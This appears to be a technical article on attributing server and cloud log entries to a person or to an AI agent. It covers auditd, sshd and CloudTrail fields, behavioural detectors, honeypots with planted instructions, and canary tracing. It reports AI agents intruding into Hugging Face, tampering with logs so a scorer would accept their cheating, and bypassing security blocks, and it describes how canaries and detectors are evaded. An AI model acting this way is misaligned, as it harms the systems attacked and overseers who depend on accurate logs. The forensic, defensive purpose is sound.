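There may also be no trail at all. Elastic warns that auditd records little until an administrator adds rules, and Ubuntu doesn't install it by default. This rule makes the kernel record every `execve` call by a 64-bit program, which covers nearly every program start:

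```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -k exec
```

If Dana's company added the rule on Friday, it would have no records of Tuesday or Thursday. Suppose it was in place all week.

### Two records of one deletion

Suppose also that on Thursday Dana logged in to web-1 and started her agent there instead of on her laptop. This gives investigators their best chance of telling her commands from the agent's, because the harness and the command run on the same machine. The two events below are constructed examples that leave out group IDs, memory addresses, security labels, and the additional records for the working directory and file paths.

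In this constructed audit record, Dana runs `rm -rf` on a release directory at her prompt on Tuesday.

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1790690531.418:8812): syscall=59 success=yes
  ppid=4120 pid=4377 auid=1000 uid=1000 euid=1000 tty=pts0 ses=31
  comm="rm" exe="/usr/bin/rm" key="exec"
type=EXECVE msg=audit(1790690531.418:8812): argc=3 a0="rm" a1="-rf"
  a2="/srv/site/releases/2026-09-14"
```

Constructed: her agent on web-1, Thursday
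type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1790869205.097:9640): syscall=59 success=yes
  ppid=9214 pid=9215 auid=1000 uid=1000 euid=1000 tty=(none) ses=34
  comm="rm" exe="/usr/bin/rm" key="exec"
type=EXECVE msg=audit(1790869205.097:9640): argc=3 a0="rm" a1="-rf"
  a2="/srv/site/releases/2026-09-14"
```

Each event consists of several records with the same timestamp and serial number. The number 59 stands for `execve`, and `success=yes` means only that `rm` started, so the event doesn't show whether the deletion worked. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* explains the fields one by one. These are the ones that bear on origin:

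| Field | What it holds | Dana, Tuesday | Agent, Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a0` to `a2` | Program name and arguments | `rm`, `-rf`, the directory | Same |
| `exe` | Path of the program file | `/usr/bin/rm` | Same |
| `uid`, `euid` | Account the program runs under | 1000 | 1000 |
| `auid` | Account used to log in | 1000 | 1000 |
| `ses` | Number of the login | 31 | 34 |
| `tty` | Terminal | `pts0` | None |
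| `pid` | Number of the process | 4377 | 9215 |
| `ppid` | Number of the parent process | 4120 | 9214 |

The process and login numbers would differ between any two deletions on different days, even if Dana typed both. A login number can help if the agent has its own login. But Dana started the harness from a login she was also using, so session 34 contains both her commands and the agent's.

The kernel fills the terminal field with the controlling terminal of the process's session, although Elastic describes it as the terminal connected to standard input. If a harness connects a command's input and output to pipes but leaves it in the session of Dana's terminal, the event still has `tty=pts0`. The constructed event has no terminal because its imaginary harness starts each command in a new session. A harness that opens a pseudoterminal for its commands would produce another value, such as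 `pts1`. Interpreting the field therefore requires knowing how the harness's programmers chose to run commands.

The parent number is the most useful difference, but an investigator has to trace it by finding the earlier event in which process 9214 started a program, then looking up that process's parent, and so on. The chain leads to Dana's login shell on Tuesday, and to a short-lived shell and then the harness on Thursday. These events alone are not enough to trace the chain reliably, because some processes never call `execve` and the system reuses old process numbers. Splunk, which makes log-analysis software, lists a detection called "Linux Auditd AI CLI Permission Override Activated" among those that use auditd's command-line records. The name suggests that the start of an AI tool can also show up in the local log.

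### What the event leaves out

An agent harness can put a label in the environment of every command it starts, but the label won't appear in the audit event. In the mailing-list exchange *Exec call auditing*, Paris (2010) recalled that the kernel logs a program's arguments but not its environment. He had rewritten parts of the code, but said that was a while ago and he might be wrong. The record formats support his recollection, since they have fields for arguments and none for the environment.

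A sample event in Splunk's *Data Source* records a command's arguments but not its environment variables. Its arguments are `sudo`, `LD_PRELOAD=./myfopen.so` and `./prog`. The second sets an environment variable, but it appears only because the user passed it to `sudo` as an argument. If the user had typed the same assignment before `./prog` without `sudo`, the shell would have put it in the environment, and the event would have contained only `./prog`.

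Commands built into the shell, such as `cd`, produce no event under this rule because they don't start a program. If an agent deleted a directory from inside a Python script, the log would show Python starting, perhaps with only the script's file name, and a search for `rm` would miss the deletion. A rule that watches the release directory would record the deletion either way, but the event would have the same identity fields.

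### Why the login ID covers the agent

The `auid` field seems the most likely to identify who ran a command. Administrators need it because the ordinary user ID, `uid`, changes. If Dana runs a command with `sudo`, `uid` becomes 0, the number for root, as it would for any other administrator.

On the Linux audit mailing list, a user asked which account auid records when someone logs in under his own account and then uses `sudo` to act as an application account. Steve Grubb (2013) replied that auid is "the account that you enter the system with" and should never change during the session. He also advised against letting anyone log in directly as root, because administrators share that account.

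*pam_loginuid* (Grubb, 2023) documents the component that sets the login ID. Programs that let people or jobs into the system, such as the SSH server and the scheduler, should use it, but `sudo` and `su` shouldn't, because they would replace the login ID with the ID of the account the user had just switched to. Once the login ID is set, each new process inherits it from its parent.

By design, `auid=1000` stays the same when Dana becomes root or starts a script that starts another script. But she also started the agent's harness, so the harness and every command it runs have `auid=1000` too. If the agent runs `sudo rm`, the event has `uid=0` and `auid=1000`, as it would if Dana had typed the command. The kernel can't make an exception for the harness because it treats it like any other program that starts programs, such as a text editor or a build tool.

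A command can carry Dana's login ID even when she isn't logged in. Grubb's list of programs that should set the login ID includes the schedulers crond and atd, so the cleanup script that a model wrote and Dana scheduled for next month will run with `auid=1000`. An agent that starts at boot as a system service normally has no login ID, which auditd writes as 4294967295, and that value would distinguish its commands from Dana's.

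If the company wants to know who is responsible for a command, auid may be the best field in the log, but it does not show that Dana submitted the command.

### Characters in a terminal

A company that wants more detail can log terminal input. According to Arch Linux's *pam_tty_audit*, the kernel doesn't audit input on any terminal by default, but an administrator can turn auditing on for chosen users. The result, often called a keystroke log, records the characters that arrive at a terminal. If an agent writes the `rm` line into an interactive shell, the log is the same as if Dana had typed the line without mistakes.

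Missing terminal input is more informative. Suppose web-1 logs Dana's terminal input, and the audit log shows `rm` starting when none of her terminals received anything. She can't have entered the command at the server's prompt at that moment, but she could have sent it from her laptop as a one-line `ssh` command, which doesn't open a terminal on the server.

Logging on Dana's laptop would help with that. According to Trmač's *pam_tty_audit(8)*, the module captures all input to an SSH session, including passwords typed into programs on the remote machine, because only the state of the local terminal matters. If the laptop ran Linux with this module enabled, it would have a copy of everything she typed on web-1 on Tuesday. That copy would include her passwords for programs there, which is a good reason for companies to hesitate to enable it.

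### What reaches web-1 over SSH

Now put the agent back on Dana's laptop, where the harness sends the deletion as a single `ssh` command. Besides its audit log, web-1 has the log of sshd, the SSH server program. At the default level, INFO, OpenSSH's sshd writes a line like this constructed one for each successful login with a key:

```
Accepted publickey for dana from 203.0.113.24 port 51514 ssh2: ED25519 SHA256:EXAMPLE
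```

It gives the account, the network address and port of the client, and a fingerprint of the key. If Dana logged in from the same desk on Tuesday with the same key, only the port would differ. The more detailed VERBOSE level adds a line when each session starts. These are constructed too:

```
Tuesday:  Starting session: shell on pts/0 for dana from 203.0.113.24 port 50822 id 0
Thursday: Starting session: command for dana from 203.0.113.24 port 51514 id 0
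```

Thursday's log line contains the word "command", but OpenSSH's developers leave out the command itself for privacy. The line shows only that the client asked to run a single command instead of opening a shell, and either Dana or her agent could have done that.

Sometimes even the login line is missing. OpenSSH clients can send new sessions through a connection that is already open. If Dana had set this up and logged in at 09:00, her agent's `ssh` command at 15:40 would go over her connection. At its default log level, sshd would not record a new login. The audit event for `rm` would also have the session number of her own 09:00 login.

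The audit events also lose their most useful difference, because on both days the chain of parent processes ends at sshd and never reaches the harness. On Tuesday the parent of `rm` is Dana's interactive bash. On Thursday it is normally sshd itself, because a bash started with `-c` to run one simple command usually replaces itself with that command without forking.

The SSH client sends the server very little about the laptop. It sends its software version, the account name, and a signature that proves it can use the private key. It then sends either a command or a request for a shell, followed by the input characters. If it requests a terminal, it includes the terminal's type and size. It can also send environment variables, but the server accepts only those its configuration allows, which on Ubuntu are mainly language settings with names that begin with `LC_`. An engineer could pass a label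 such as `LC_ORIGIN=agent` this way, but neither log would contain it, because sshd doesn't log the variables it accepts at INFO or VERBOSE, and audit events don't include the environment.

The harness, the tool call with its ID, the conversation and any approval prompt all stay on the laptop. The process that started `ssh` also stays there, and it would have shown whether a person or an agent issued the command.

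### A cloud provider's log

Suppose web-1 runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the company keeps a snapshot of its disk there as a backup. Dana or her agent could delete the snapshot from the laptop with the command `aws ec2 delete-snapshot`. AWS's command-line program turns this into a signed request, and CloudTrail, the provider's audit service, logs the request. This is a constructed event, much shortened:

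```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-10-01T15:52:40Z",
  "eventName": "DeleteSnapshot",
  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.24",
  "userAgent": "aws-cli/2 (example)",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "IAMUser",
    "userName": "dana",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE",
    "sessionContext": {
      "attributes": {
        "creationDate": "2026-10-01T08:05:12Z",
        "mfaAuthenticated": "true"
      }
    }
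  },
  "requestParameters": { "snapshotId": "snap-example" }
}
```

When a shell command calls AWS, the CloudTrail event has no process number, parent process or terminal, because AWS receives only the web request. The event's `userIdentity` block identifies the access key that signed the request and the user who owns that key.

`mfaAuthenticated` is true if the user passed multi-factor authentication, for example by entering a code from a phone, when she obtained the temporary key. Dana obtained this one at 08:05. The key keeps working for hours, and a program running under her account on the laptop can usually read it from her home directory. The agent's request at 15:52 would therefore have the same "true" as one she made herself.

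The `userAgent` string is the closest thing in the log to a record of which software made the call. The client writes it, and AWS doesn't check it. If Dana and her agent both use the `aws` program, their strings are the same. The environment variable `AWS_SDK_UA_APP_ID` adds an application name, so a company could have its harness label the agent's calls. But the agent could unset the variable, and Dana could set it in her own shell. A string containing the name of a software library that Dana never uses directly would be decent evidence that she didn't type the command, provided nobody had a reason to fake it.

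### Testing the argument

An opinion column in the security publication SC Media claims that when agents go through login systems built for people, the resulting authentication events are indistinguishable from human sessions. The column offers no worked example, and the two events from web-1 show that the point doesn't carry over to every log. The argument behind it can be put as three premises:

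1. The log identifies a credential.
2. The agent uses the person's credential.
3. Nothing else that reaches the log depends on whether the person or the agent acted.

If all three are true, an entry's likelihood ratio is 1, so it is no evidence of who submitted the command.

Logs identify credentials because a user number, a key fingerprint and an access key are the only identifiers the machine has. The usual defence is that each account belongs to one person, so the credential identifies that person. Grubb's advice against root logins rests on the same idea. This used to be a fairly safe assumption for Dana's account, with known exceptions such as an intruder using a stolen password or a scheduled script running instructions a person had chosen beforehand. It is less safe now that an agent chooses commands with her permission during the working day, while she uses the same account.

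Dana and her company decide whether the agent uses her credential. It does by default, but not if the company gives the agent its own account or if the agent runs on a provider's servers with a separate key. The second premise is therefore the easiest to make false, and the argument fails for any system where it is false.

Taken literally, the third premise is false. When the harness runs on web-1 and the log covers every program start, the chain of parent processes depends heavily on who submitted the command. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chain leads to the harness for 98% of the agent's deletions and for 1% of Dana's, since she occasionally types a command into the harness's chat box. The likelihood ratio for a deletion with such a chain is 98. Multiplying the earlier example's odds of 1 to 4 by 98 gives 24.5 to 1, or a probability of about 96% that the agent submitted the deletion.

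Over SSH the premise is much closer to the truth. The main difference left in the logs is whether the client asked for a shell or a single command, which the earlier example gave a likelihood ratio of 3. A single command leaves four signs: the audit event has no terminal, sshd's VERBOSE line contains the word "command", and the terminal input log and shell history are both empty. Because all four follow from the same fact, their combined ratio is still 3. Treating them as independent would wrongly multiply the ratio to 81 and raise the probability of an agent to 95%.

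web-1 also receives the wording of each command and the hour and pace of the session. These can depend on who is acting, but they are the same kind of behavioural hint found in shell history. No field in either remote log directly records the actor. The `userAgent` field is a partial exception, but it contains whatever the client sends.

The remote log can still help investigators find better evidence. Web-1 records the client's address, its port number and the time. If the laptop keeps a record of which process opened which connection, investigators can match port 51514 at 15:40 on Thursday to one `ssh` process, and other records on the laptop may show what started it. Without the laptop's records, they can't use the port number to identify the process.

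### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, investigators at two companies had to match records in this way. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. The intruder acted on Hugging Face's servers, but the full record of what had chosen those actions was somewhere else.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent framework that seemed to be built on a security research harness. The company didn't know which language model the framework used, or whether the model was commercial or freely downloadable.

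The disclosure doesn't explain step by step how Hugging Face ruled out a person, but the volume of actions must have helped. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That averages one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days and nights, which nobody could sustain by typing. A person could have written scripts that did, however, so the pace is better evidence of automation than of a language model. Pace also can't help identify who made a single deletion on web-1, because it can only be measured across several actions.

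Hugging Face also had some of the agent's logs. The agent had been working from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on another provider's infrastructure, and Hugging Face retrieved the logs from there while stopping the intrusion. In Dana's case, this would be like having part of the laptop. Investigators matched the agent's logs to shell commands and compared them with Hugging Face's own platform logs. They used AI agents to sort through the material, which by the company's estimate took hours instead of days.

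Even this didn't identify the model by 16 July. The actions themselves didn't help, since a person could have carried them out. In a passage quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company writes that a capable human attacker could have found and used the same flaws. The credentials would have misled anyone who used them to identify the attacker, because some belonged to Hugging Face users who had accidentally exposed them online and had no part in the intrusion.

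OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the intrusion to OpenAI by comparing what each had found. On 20 July, while investigating alerts on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside service. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion by the time OpenAI contacted it. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. The hostname alone would have been weak evidence, because an intruder can leave a false one. The match in credentials and storage account between the two investigations is much harder to explain away.

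On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking abilities. In a later technical report, it distinguished the actions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI could tell them apart because it had run the tests and knew which model was behind each agent. Hugging Face stated in its timeline, written after OpenAI came forward, that no human directed the individual steps. A list of 17,600 actions can't establish that, because a person's instructions would be in a conversation on the attacker's side.

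OpenAI's records also showed that there was more than one actor, although Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent". The research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently reviewed the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026).

By design, many of OpenAI's research environments used one shared credential for an internal server that supplied software packages, so nobody could have used that server's credential log to tell the agents, or even the models, apart. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July, after agents had broken into the server but before the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers instead used transcripts and messages, which do distinguish the agents. Records on the actor's side are also vulnerable, because the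 actor may be able to access them. According to Greenblatt, the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to make the test's scorer accept their cheating.

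## Inferring the origin from behaviour and planted text

If no field in the logs on web-1 identifies the actor, investigators can still look at how the commands were run. Agents tend to work faster than people, recover from errors sooner, run more commands and word them differently. But people and ordinary scripts can produce the same patterns.

### Pauses and bursts

An agent's commands often come in bursts. The model takes a few seconds to produce its next action, and the harness runs it immediately. If one reply contains several commands, they may start almost together. A log of the session would have many very short gaps between commands, some long ones and few of medium length.

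Dana can produce the same pattern by pasting six lines from a setup guide into her shell. Bash runs them one after another, and then nothing runs while she reads the output. A deployment script that waits for a server to restart between steps also produces it. The agent's own pattern can disappear if the harness asks for permission, because the gap before each command then includes the time Dana takes to click Allow.

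Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested a version of this clue in web browsers. They expected agents to have a "pause-think-act" rhythm. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a browser-automation library, and trained classifiers to tell these apart from human sessions and simulated bots. Four of their 17 behavioural measurements, including how much the gaps between actions varied, were meant to capture the rhythm. When the researchers removed measurements one at a time, the classifier still detected every agent after all four timing measurements were gone. The last two measurements it needed were the rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in how long clicks lasted.

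Both reflect how Playwright operates a browser, since it can click a button without the stream of small movements that a physical mouse produces. The classifier identified all 524 agent sessions even when the researchers replayed real people's cursor paths in them. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents did ordinary web tasks, so the classifier might have learned to tell the tasks apart. But it still caught every agent after Choudhary and colleagues removed the measurements most closely tied to the task, including typing and scrolling.

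The browser study can't show whether timing would work on web-1, because a shell receives characters and has no mouse movements or clicks to measure. It suggests looking for traces of the software that delivers an agent's actions instead of the timing of the model's actions. On a server, those traces would be signs of how the harness starts a command, such as a missing terminal. Dana can also produce that sign with a one-line `ssh` command.

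### Corrections, volume and style

*When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis of data from the security company Sophos's customers' Windows machines, includes an example of fast error correction. OpenAI's Codex was trying to download a Python installer from python.org. At 06:47:35 it used `certutil`, a Windows certificate tool that can also download files, and Sophos's software blocked the attempt. One second later Codex tried again with a different output path. About ten minutes later it ran several more variations, then switched three seconds later to `bitsadmin`, another built-in tool that can download files.

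Few people could change a path and press Enter within a second, but a script easily can. Many installation scripts try another download program if the first fails. Sophos argues that switching tools when blocked separates an active attacker from a "dumb script", but that's true only if the script's author didn't include any alternatives.

A script can't respond sensibly to an error that its author didn't anticipate, so the content of a correction is better evidence than its speed. If a command fails because someone has renamed a directory, and the next command uses the new name from the error message, a person or an agent probably read the message. If only a second passed between the two commands, an agent is more likely. Even then, a person might have used a tool that suggests a corrected version of a failed command and lets them accept it with one key.

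Command volume is easy to measure but is weak evidence unless it is extreme. Dana can type one loop that starts `rm` 300 times. A program that configures fifty servers overnight may run thousands of commands that an administrator wrote months ago. A high count, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, points to automation but doesn't show that a model chose the commands.

Command style is evidence of who composed a command, but someone else may have submitted it, as when a user pastes a line from a chatbot. A line in much the same style could also come from a colleague's notes. Style can mislead automatic detection rules too. Sophos has a rule, more than five years old, that detects a string-formatting trick attackers use to lightly disguise malicious PowerShell commands. Agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting, and Sophos has had to tighten the rule to reduce false alarms.

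### Agents that trip rules written for intruders

Agents set off many rules besides the PowerShell one. Sophos examined seven days of data from June 2026 and counted the machines on which its software had blocked something an agent started. Rules against credential access (attempts to get stored passwords and similar secrets) accounted for 56.2% of the total. Execution rules, which cover suspicious ways of running code, accounted for another 28.8%.

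The most frequently triggered credential rule blocks programs that decrypt a browser's saved data. One cause was GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents, whose browsing skill used PowerShell to decrypt browser data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless in context but thinks the rule should have fired. In another case, Claude Code, running with its permission prompts turned off, closed the user's browser and ran a Python script that accessed the browser's stored credentials. The same process tree includes a command that lists the entries in Windows Credential Manager. Either a thief or a developer moving her own passwords to a new machine might run similar commands.

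These percentages show how blocks are divided among rules when an agent is already known to be involved. Sophos doesn't report what share of credential alerts agents cause, which an analyst with a single such alert needs to know. For a likelihood ratio, its figures help estimate the probability of an alert if an agent acted, but not the probability if a person did.

Sophos selected events "downstream" of AI agents, and its examples trace commands back through parent processes to programs such as Claude Code, so it too didn't identify the agents by their behaviour. Advice reported by The Hacker News in July 2026 relies on the same evidence. Under that advice, companies can reduce false alarms from routine agent work by tying exceptions to the agent's parent process, its working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from, but should keep the credential rules in force for both agents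 and people.

Sophos calls its data a "first-pass, short signal dump" and says the shift isn't large yet. One week of data from one company's customers can't establish how common these alerts are elsewhere, but the individual cases show that defenders can no longer infer an intruder just from the use of methods typical of intruders.

### The behavioural twin

More elaborate rules might seem like the solution. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that rules about behaviour alone have a limit. They divide what a detector can observe about a running program $p$ into two parts:

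$$x(p) = (\beta(p), \iota(p))$$

Here $\beta(p)$ is the behaviour of a program $p$, which includes the process tree, the kinds of command, and the number and timing of network connections. Its identity, $\iota(p)$, consists of the names of the software and of the remote services it contacts. Two programs $a$ and $b$ are behavioural twins if $\beta(a) = \beta(b)$ but $\iota(a) \neq \iota(b)$.

A detector $f$ that uses only behaviour has the same input for both twins, so $f(a) = f(b)$. If $a$ is an agent and $b$ isn't, the detector must either miss $a$ or wrongly flag $b$. The proof is trivial, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, so its importance depends on whether twins exist in practice. They are easy to make. If an agent contacts a model every few seconds and passes commands to a shell, replacing the model with an online package index produces an ordinary automation script with the same behaviour.

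The argument doesn't rule out every behavioural detector. Models stream their replies in small pieces, and an agent may run a command just as a reply ends. Ordinary scripts may do neither, so a detector that measured these patterns might distinguish them from agents. Canale and Soulis leave such a detector to future work and test two simpler rules.

Their test used one Windows laptop, with five runs of each case. The 12 synthetic agents contained no working model. Most contacted a real model service every few seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell each time. The test also included three AI components that were not agents by themselves, such as a program that contacts a model but has no tools. Three of the nine benign workloads were twins, which ran the agents' scripts but contacted two package indexes and a Microsoft service instead of a model. Five others were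 common developer tasks, such as `npm install` and `git clone`. The last ran `git` commands in a loop and had inherited a setting containing a model service's address.

The first behavioural rule flags a program such as Python or Node.js if it has an encrypted web connection and one of its child or grandchild processes is a shell. The second applies the same test to any program. Canale and Soulis compared both rules with a list of known program names and with their own tool, Agent Detector. The table counts a case as flagged if the method flagged it in most of the five runs under a standard user account.

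| Method | Agents flagged (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | Other benign workloads flagged (of 6) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First behavioural rule | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second behavioural rule | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both rules flagged every twin because each has an encrypted connection and a shell, and neither rule checks what is at the other end of the connection. They also flagged `npm install`, which downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts through a shell. Elsewhere on the laptop, the second rule flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer, as well as a real copy of Claude Code.

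Agent Detector also identifies the remote service, using a catalogue of 184 entries for model services and related sites. It compares a program's connections with the addresses some providers publish and with Windows's cache of recently looked-up site names. The agent rule then looks for a shell running beneath a program that is connected to a model. The twins fail the first part of this test, so the detector doesn't flag them.

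The perfect score may overstate Agent Detector's accuracy. The tool caught two of the agents in only three of five runs, and Canale and Soulis had corrected it after seeing earlier errors on the same test. The test also included only nine benign workloads. If these were a random sample, zero false flags would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-flag rate of up to about 34%.

The scans also took place seconds after each agent started, when its connections were easiest to identify. For providers that share network addresses with other sites, the tool could recognise a connection only until Windows's record of the site name expired, which took at most five minutes. In a separate test, the tool scanned at random intervals and detected an intermittently connecting agent in 15 of 40 scans. It also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay, and one running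 inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop.

Agent Detector looks for agent software, but finding it doesn't establish who submitted a particular command, such as Thursday's deletion. An editor can be connected to a model while Dana types in its built-in terminal. And if the agent runs on her laptop, web-1 has no connection to the model service. The connection to web-1 comes from the laptop on both days, so Dana's one-line `ssh` command and the agent's can still look identical from the server's side.

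### Planted instructions

A defender can also put text where an agent will read it and watch how the agent responds. Reworr and Volkov (2025) did this for the research organisation Palisade in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. They used a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable server meant to attract attackers, which accepted SSH logins and had instructions for language models in its login banner, command output and files. One banner, presented as an important message, included a request for the model to run a made-up command, `cat8193`.

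The test first checked whether a visitor followed the planted instruction. An ordinary attack script would ignore it, so a visitor that followed it was probably a model or a person. The test then used response time to distinguish between the two. In the researchers' trials, agents built on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read and type. Response time alone could not identify agents, because most of the ordinary bots that attacked the server also responded in under 1.7 seconds.

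Over about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential agents, meaning visitors that followed a planted instruction, whether or not they were fast. One of them often waited more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was more likely a person who had followed the instruction. If ordinary bots had followed the instruction by chance once in a million attempts, they alone would have produced about eight flags. But a bot seems unlikely to enter `cat8193` by chance, and some of the planted instructions also required an answer, such as the name of the first US president.

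The method has probably become less sensitive since these results were obtained. The 1.7-second limit came from one older model, and an agent that reasons at length before acting can easily exceed it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models and harnesses behind attacks, reports that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist planted instructions. Agents can also learn to avoid the trap. In work the paper cites, a hacking agent called Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt included clues to look for, and 19% of the time without them. Two newer decoy systems, AgentSnare and AgentTrap, try to keep an attacking agent occupied with fake files or responses, but *Say Shibboleth* notes that neither identifies the model or harness.

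Following a planted instruction is still strong evidence of an agent, but ignoring one is weaker evidence of a person than it used to be. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people never follow the instruction. If 90% of agents follow it, ignoring it has a likelihood ratio (agent to person) of 0.1, which is good evidence against an agent. If only 10% of agents follow it, the ratio is 0.9, which is almost no evidence.

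Dana's company would have another reason not to use this test on its own staff. It wants its agents to ignore instructions planted in files and server output, because a poisoned README file works the same way as the test. An agent that revealed itself by following the planted instructions would therefore have a security problem.

### Planted text that a vendor can find

In the canary protocol that Chocron and colleagues first published in May 2026, the agent only has to read the planted text, or canary; it doesn't have to obey any instruction. If the agent's model runs on a vendor's servers, the harness normally sends the vendor what the agent has read, and the vendor logs the request under an account.

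An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the canary where the agent is likely to find it and notes when the agent reads it. It then sends the canary and a narrow time window to the vendors. Each vendor searches the model inputs it logged in that window and looks up the account behind any match. The vendor can then warn the account holder, suspend the account, or return the match for investigation or legal process.

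The simplest canary is a unique string, such as a reference code or a filename. When the operator wasn't trying to hide, a search for reference codes found every one that researchers had put into a conversation. A string planted on a web page may never reach the log, because software that cleans up or summarises the page before the model reads it can remove the string. In tests with a hacking agent and two programs that filtered its input, filenames and visible text were more likely to reach the model than metadata and hidden form fields.

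A malicious operator can destroy exact strings by rewriting everything before sending it to the vendor. The protocol therefore also uses semantic canaries, which are properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Any one property may be common, so the authorised party secretly draws several at random from a longer list and works them all into the text. The vendor reports a match if a classifier finds enough of them in one session.

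In the conversation tests, with five properties planted and at least three required for a match, the vendor found 96.4% of the marked sessions and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. An operator who knew the full list and rewrote every property on it reduced the share found to 19.2%. Evasion was less effective in the hacking tests, where the share found fell from 96.4% to 71.4%. In separate hacking tests with six planted properties, rewriting also reduced the share of challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17%.

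If a large vendor had 100,000 other sessions active in the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 1,500 false matches alongside the one session the police wanted. With nine properties planted and six required, the rate was 0.20%, or about 200 false matches, but the vendor found only 79.0% of marked conversations. The protocol therefore returns a ranked list of candidates for someone to review. A long random string largely avoids false matches because it is very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session.

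Suppose web-1's SSH login banner had contained such a string. The SSH client normally prints the banner even when it runs a single command, so on Thursday the harness could have captured the string with the command's output and sent it to the vendor. On Tuesday the string would have appeared only in Dana's terminal. A file with a unique name in the release directory wouldn't have worked, because `rm -rf` normally doesn't print the names of the files it deletes, so the agent wouldn't have seen the name.

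A match would show that the string reached a model, but not that an agent submitted the deletion. Dana might have copied the banner and other terminal output into a chatbot to ask a question. The protocol assumes that vendors also log the model's replies, and a reply from Thursday at 15:40 with a tool call containing the `rm` command would be much better evidence than the match. The absence of a match proves little, because the company may have asked the wrong vendor, and the protocol doesn't cover models that run on the operator's own machines.

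### How many flags are right?

Suppose the company has a detector that flags 90% of agent-run sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. How far to trust a flag depends on those rates and on the share of sessions that agents run.

If agents run 100 of 10,000 sessions (1%), the detector flags 90 of those 100 and 198 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 288 flags, or about 31%, are correct. The next table repeats the calculation for larger shares of agent-run sessions.

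| Share of sessions run by agents | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Unflagged sessions that agents ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% | 9.3% |

Every row uses the same detector, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. As agents become more common, both flagged and unflagged sessions are more likely to come from an agent, so the flags become more reliable and the absence of a flag becomes less so. At a 50% share, a company that treated every unflagged session as human would misclassify one in eleven of them.

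A weaker rule does much worse when agents are rare. In the Windows test, the first behavioural rule flagged 9 of 12 agents and 4 of 9 benign workloads. If those rates held for 10,000 sessions, of which 1% were run by agents, the rule would produce 75 correct flags and 4,400 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Real workloads would probably give fewer false flags, since Canale and Soulis built the twins to defeat rules like this one.

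The share of sessions run by agents depends on which sessions an investigator is examining. On the open internet in 2024 it may have been tiny, while on a server used by developers who all run agents it could easily be half. It can also differ between Dana and a colleague who rarely uses an agent, so a company-wide figure may be badly wrong for either of them.

Counting flags doesn't give the share directly. In the 1% example, the detector flags 2.88% of all sessions, nearly three times the true share. If the company knows the detector's error rates, it can correct for them:

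$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-flag rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-flag rate}} = \frac{0.0288 - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02} = 0.01$$

The correction is sensitive to small errors when agents are rare. If the company believed the false-flag rate was 2.5% instead of 2%, it would estimate a share of about 0.4%. To measure the false-flag rate properly, it needs a set of sessions whose origin it already knows from evidence other than their behaviour.

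## Recording the origin when the command is launched

That other evidence is easiest to collect when the harness starts the command. The harness still has the tool call in memory then, along with its ID, the session and the name of the model. Almost none of this reaches the logs on web-1. Developers have tried to save it with environment variables, logging programs that the harness calls, and signatures on the resulting log entries. A tracer in the kernel can also follow the agent's processes without help from the harness.

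### Markers

Claude Code sets the environment variable `CLAUDECODE` to 1 in the programs it starts. Such markers mainly help other software adapt. For instance, a test program might print shorter output when a model will read it. Nering's *feat(bash): set CRUSH=1, AGENT=crush and AI_AGENT=crush* added three markers to the coding agent Crush in eight lines of code, so that tools could detect when Crush was running them.

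`CRUSH` is specific to that product, while `AGENT` and `AI_AGENT` are attempts at a common name. According to *is-ai-agent 0.5.0*, the documentation for a detection library, `AGENT` comes from a proposal called agents.md and `AI_AGENT` from a package by the web-hosting company Vercel. Vercel promotes `AI_AGENT` as a universal standard, but many products still have their own variables. The list in Laravel's *agent detector* includes `GEMINI_CLI` for Gemini, `CURSOR_AGENT` for Cursor and three variables for Codex.

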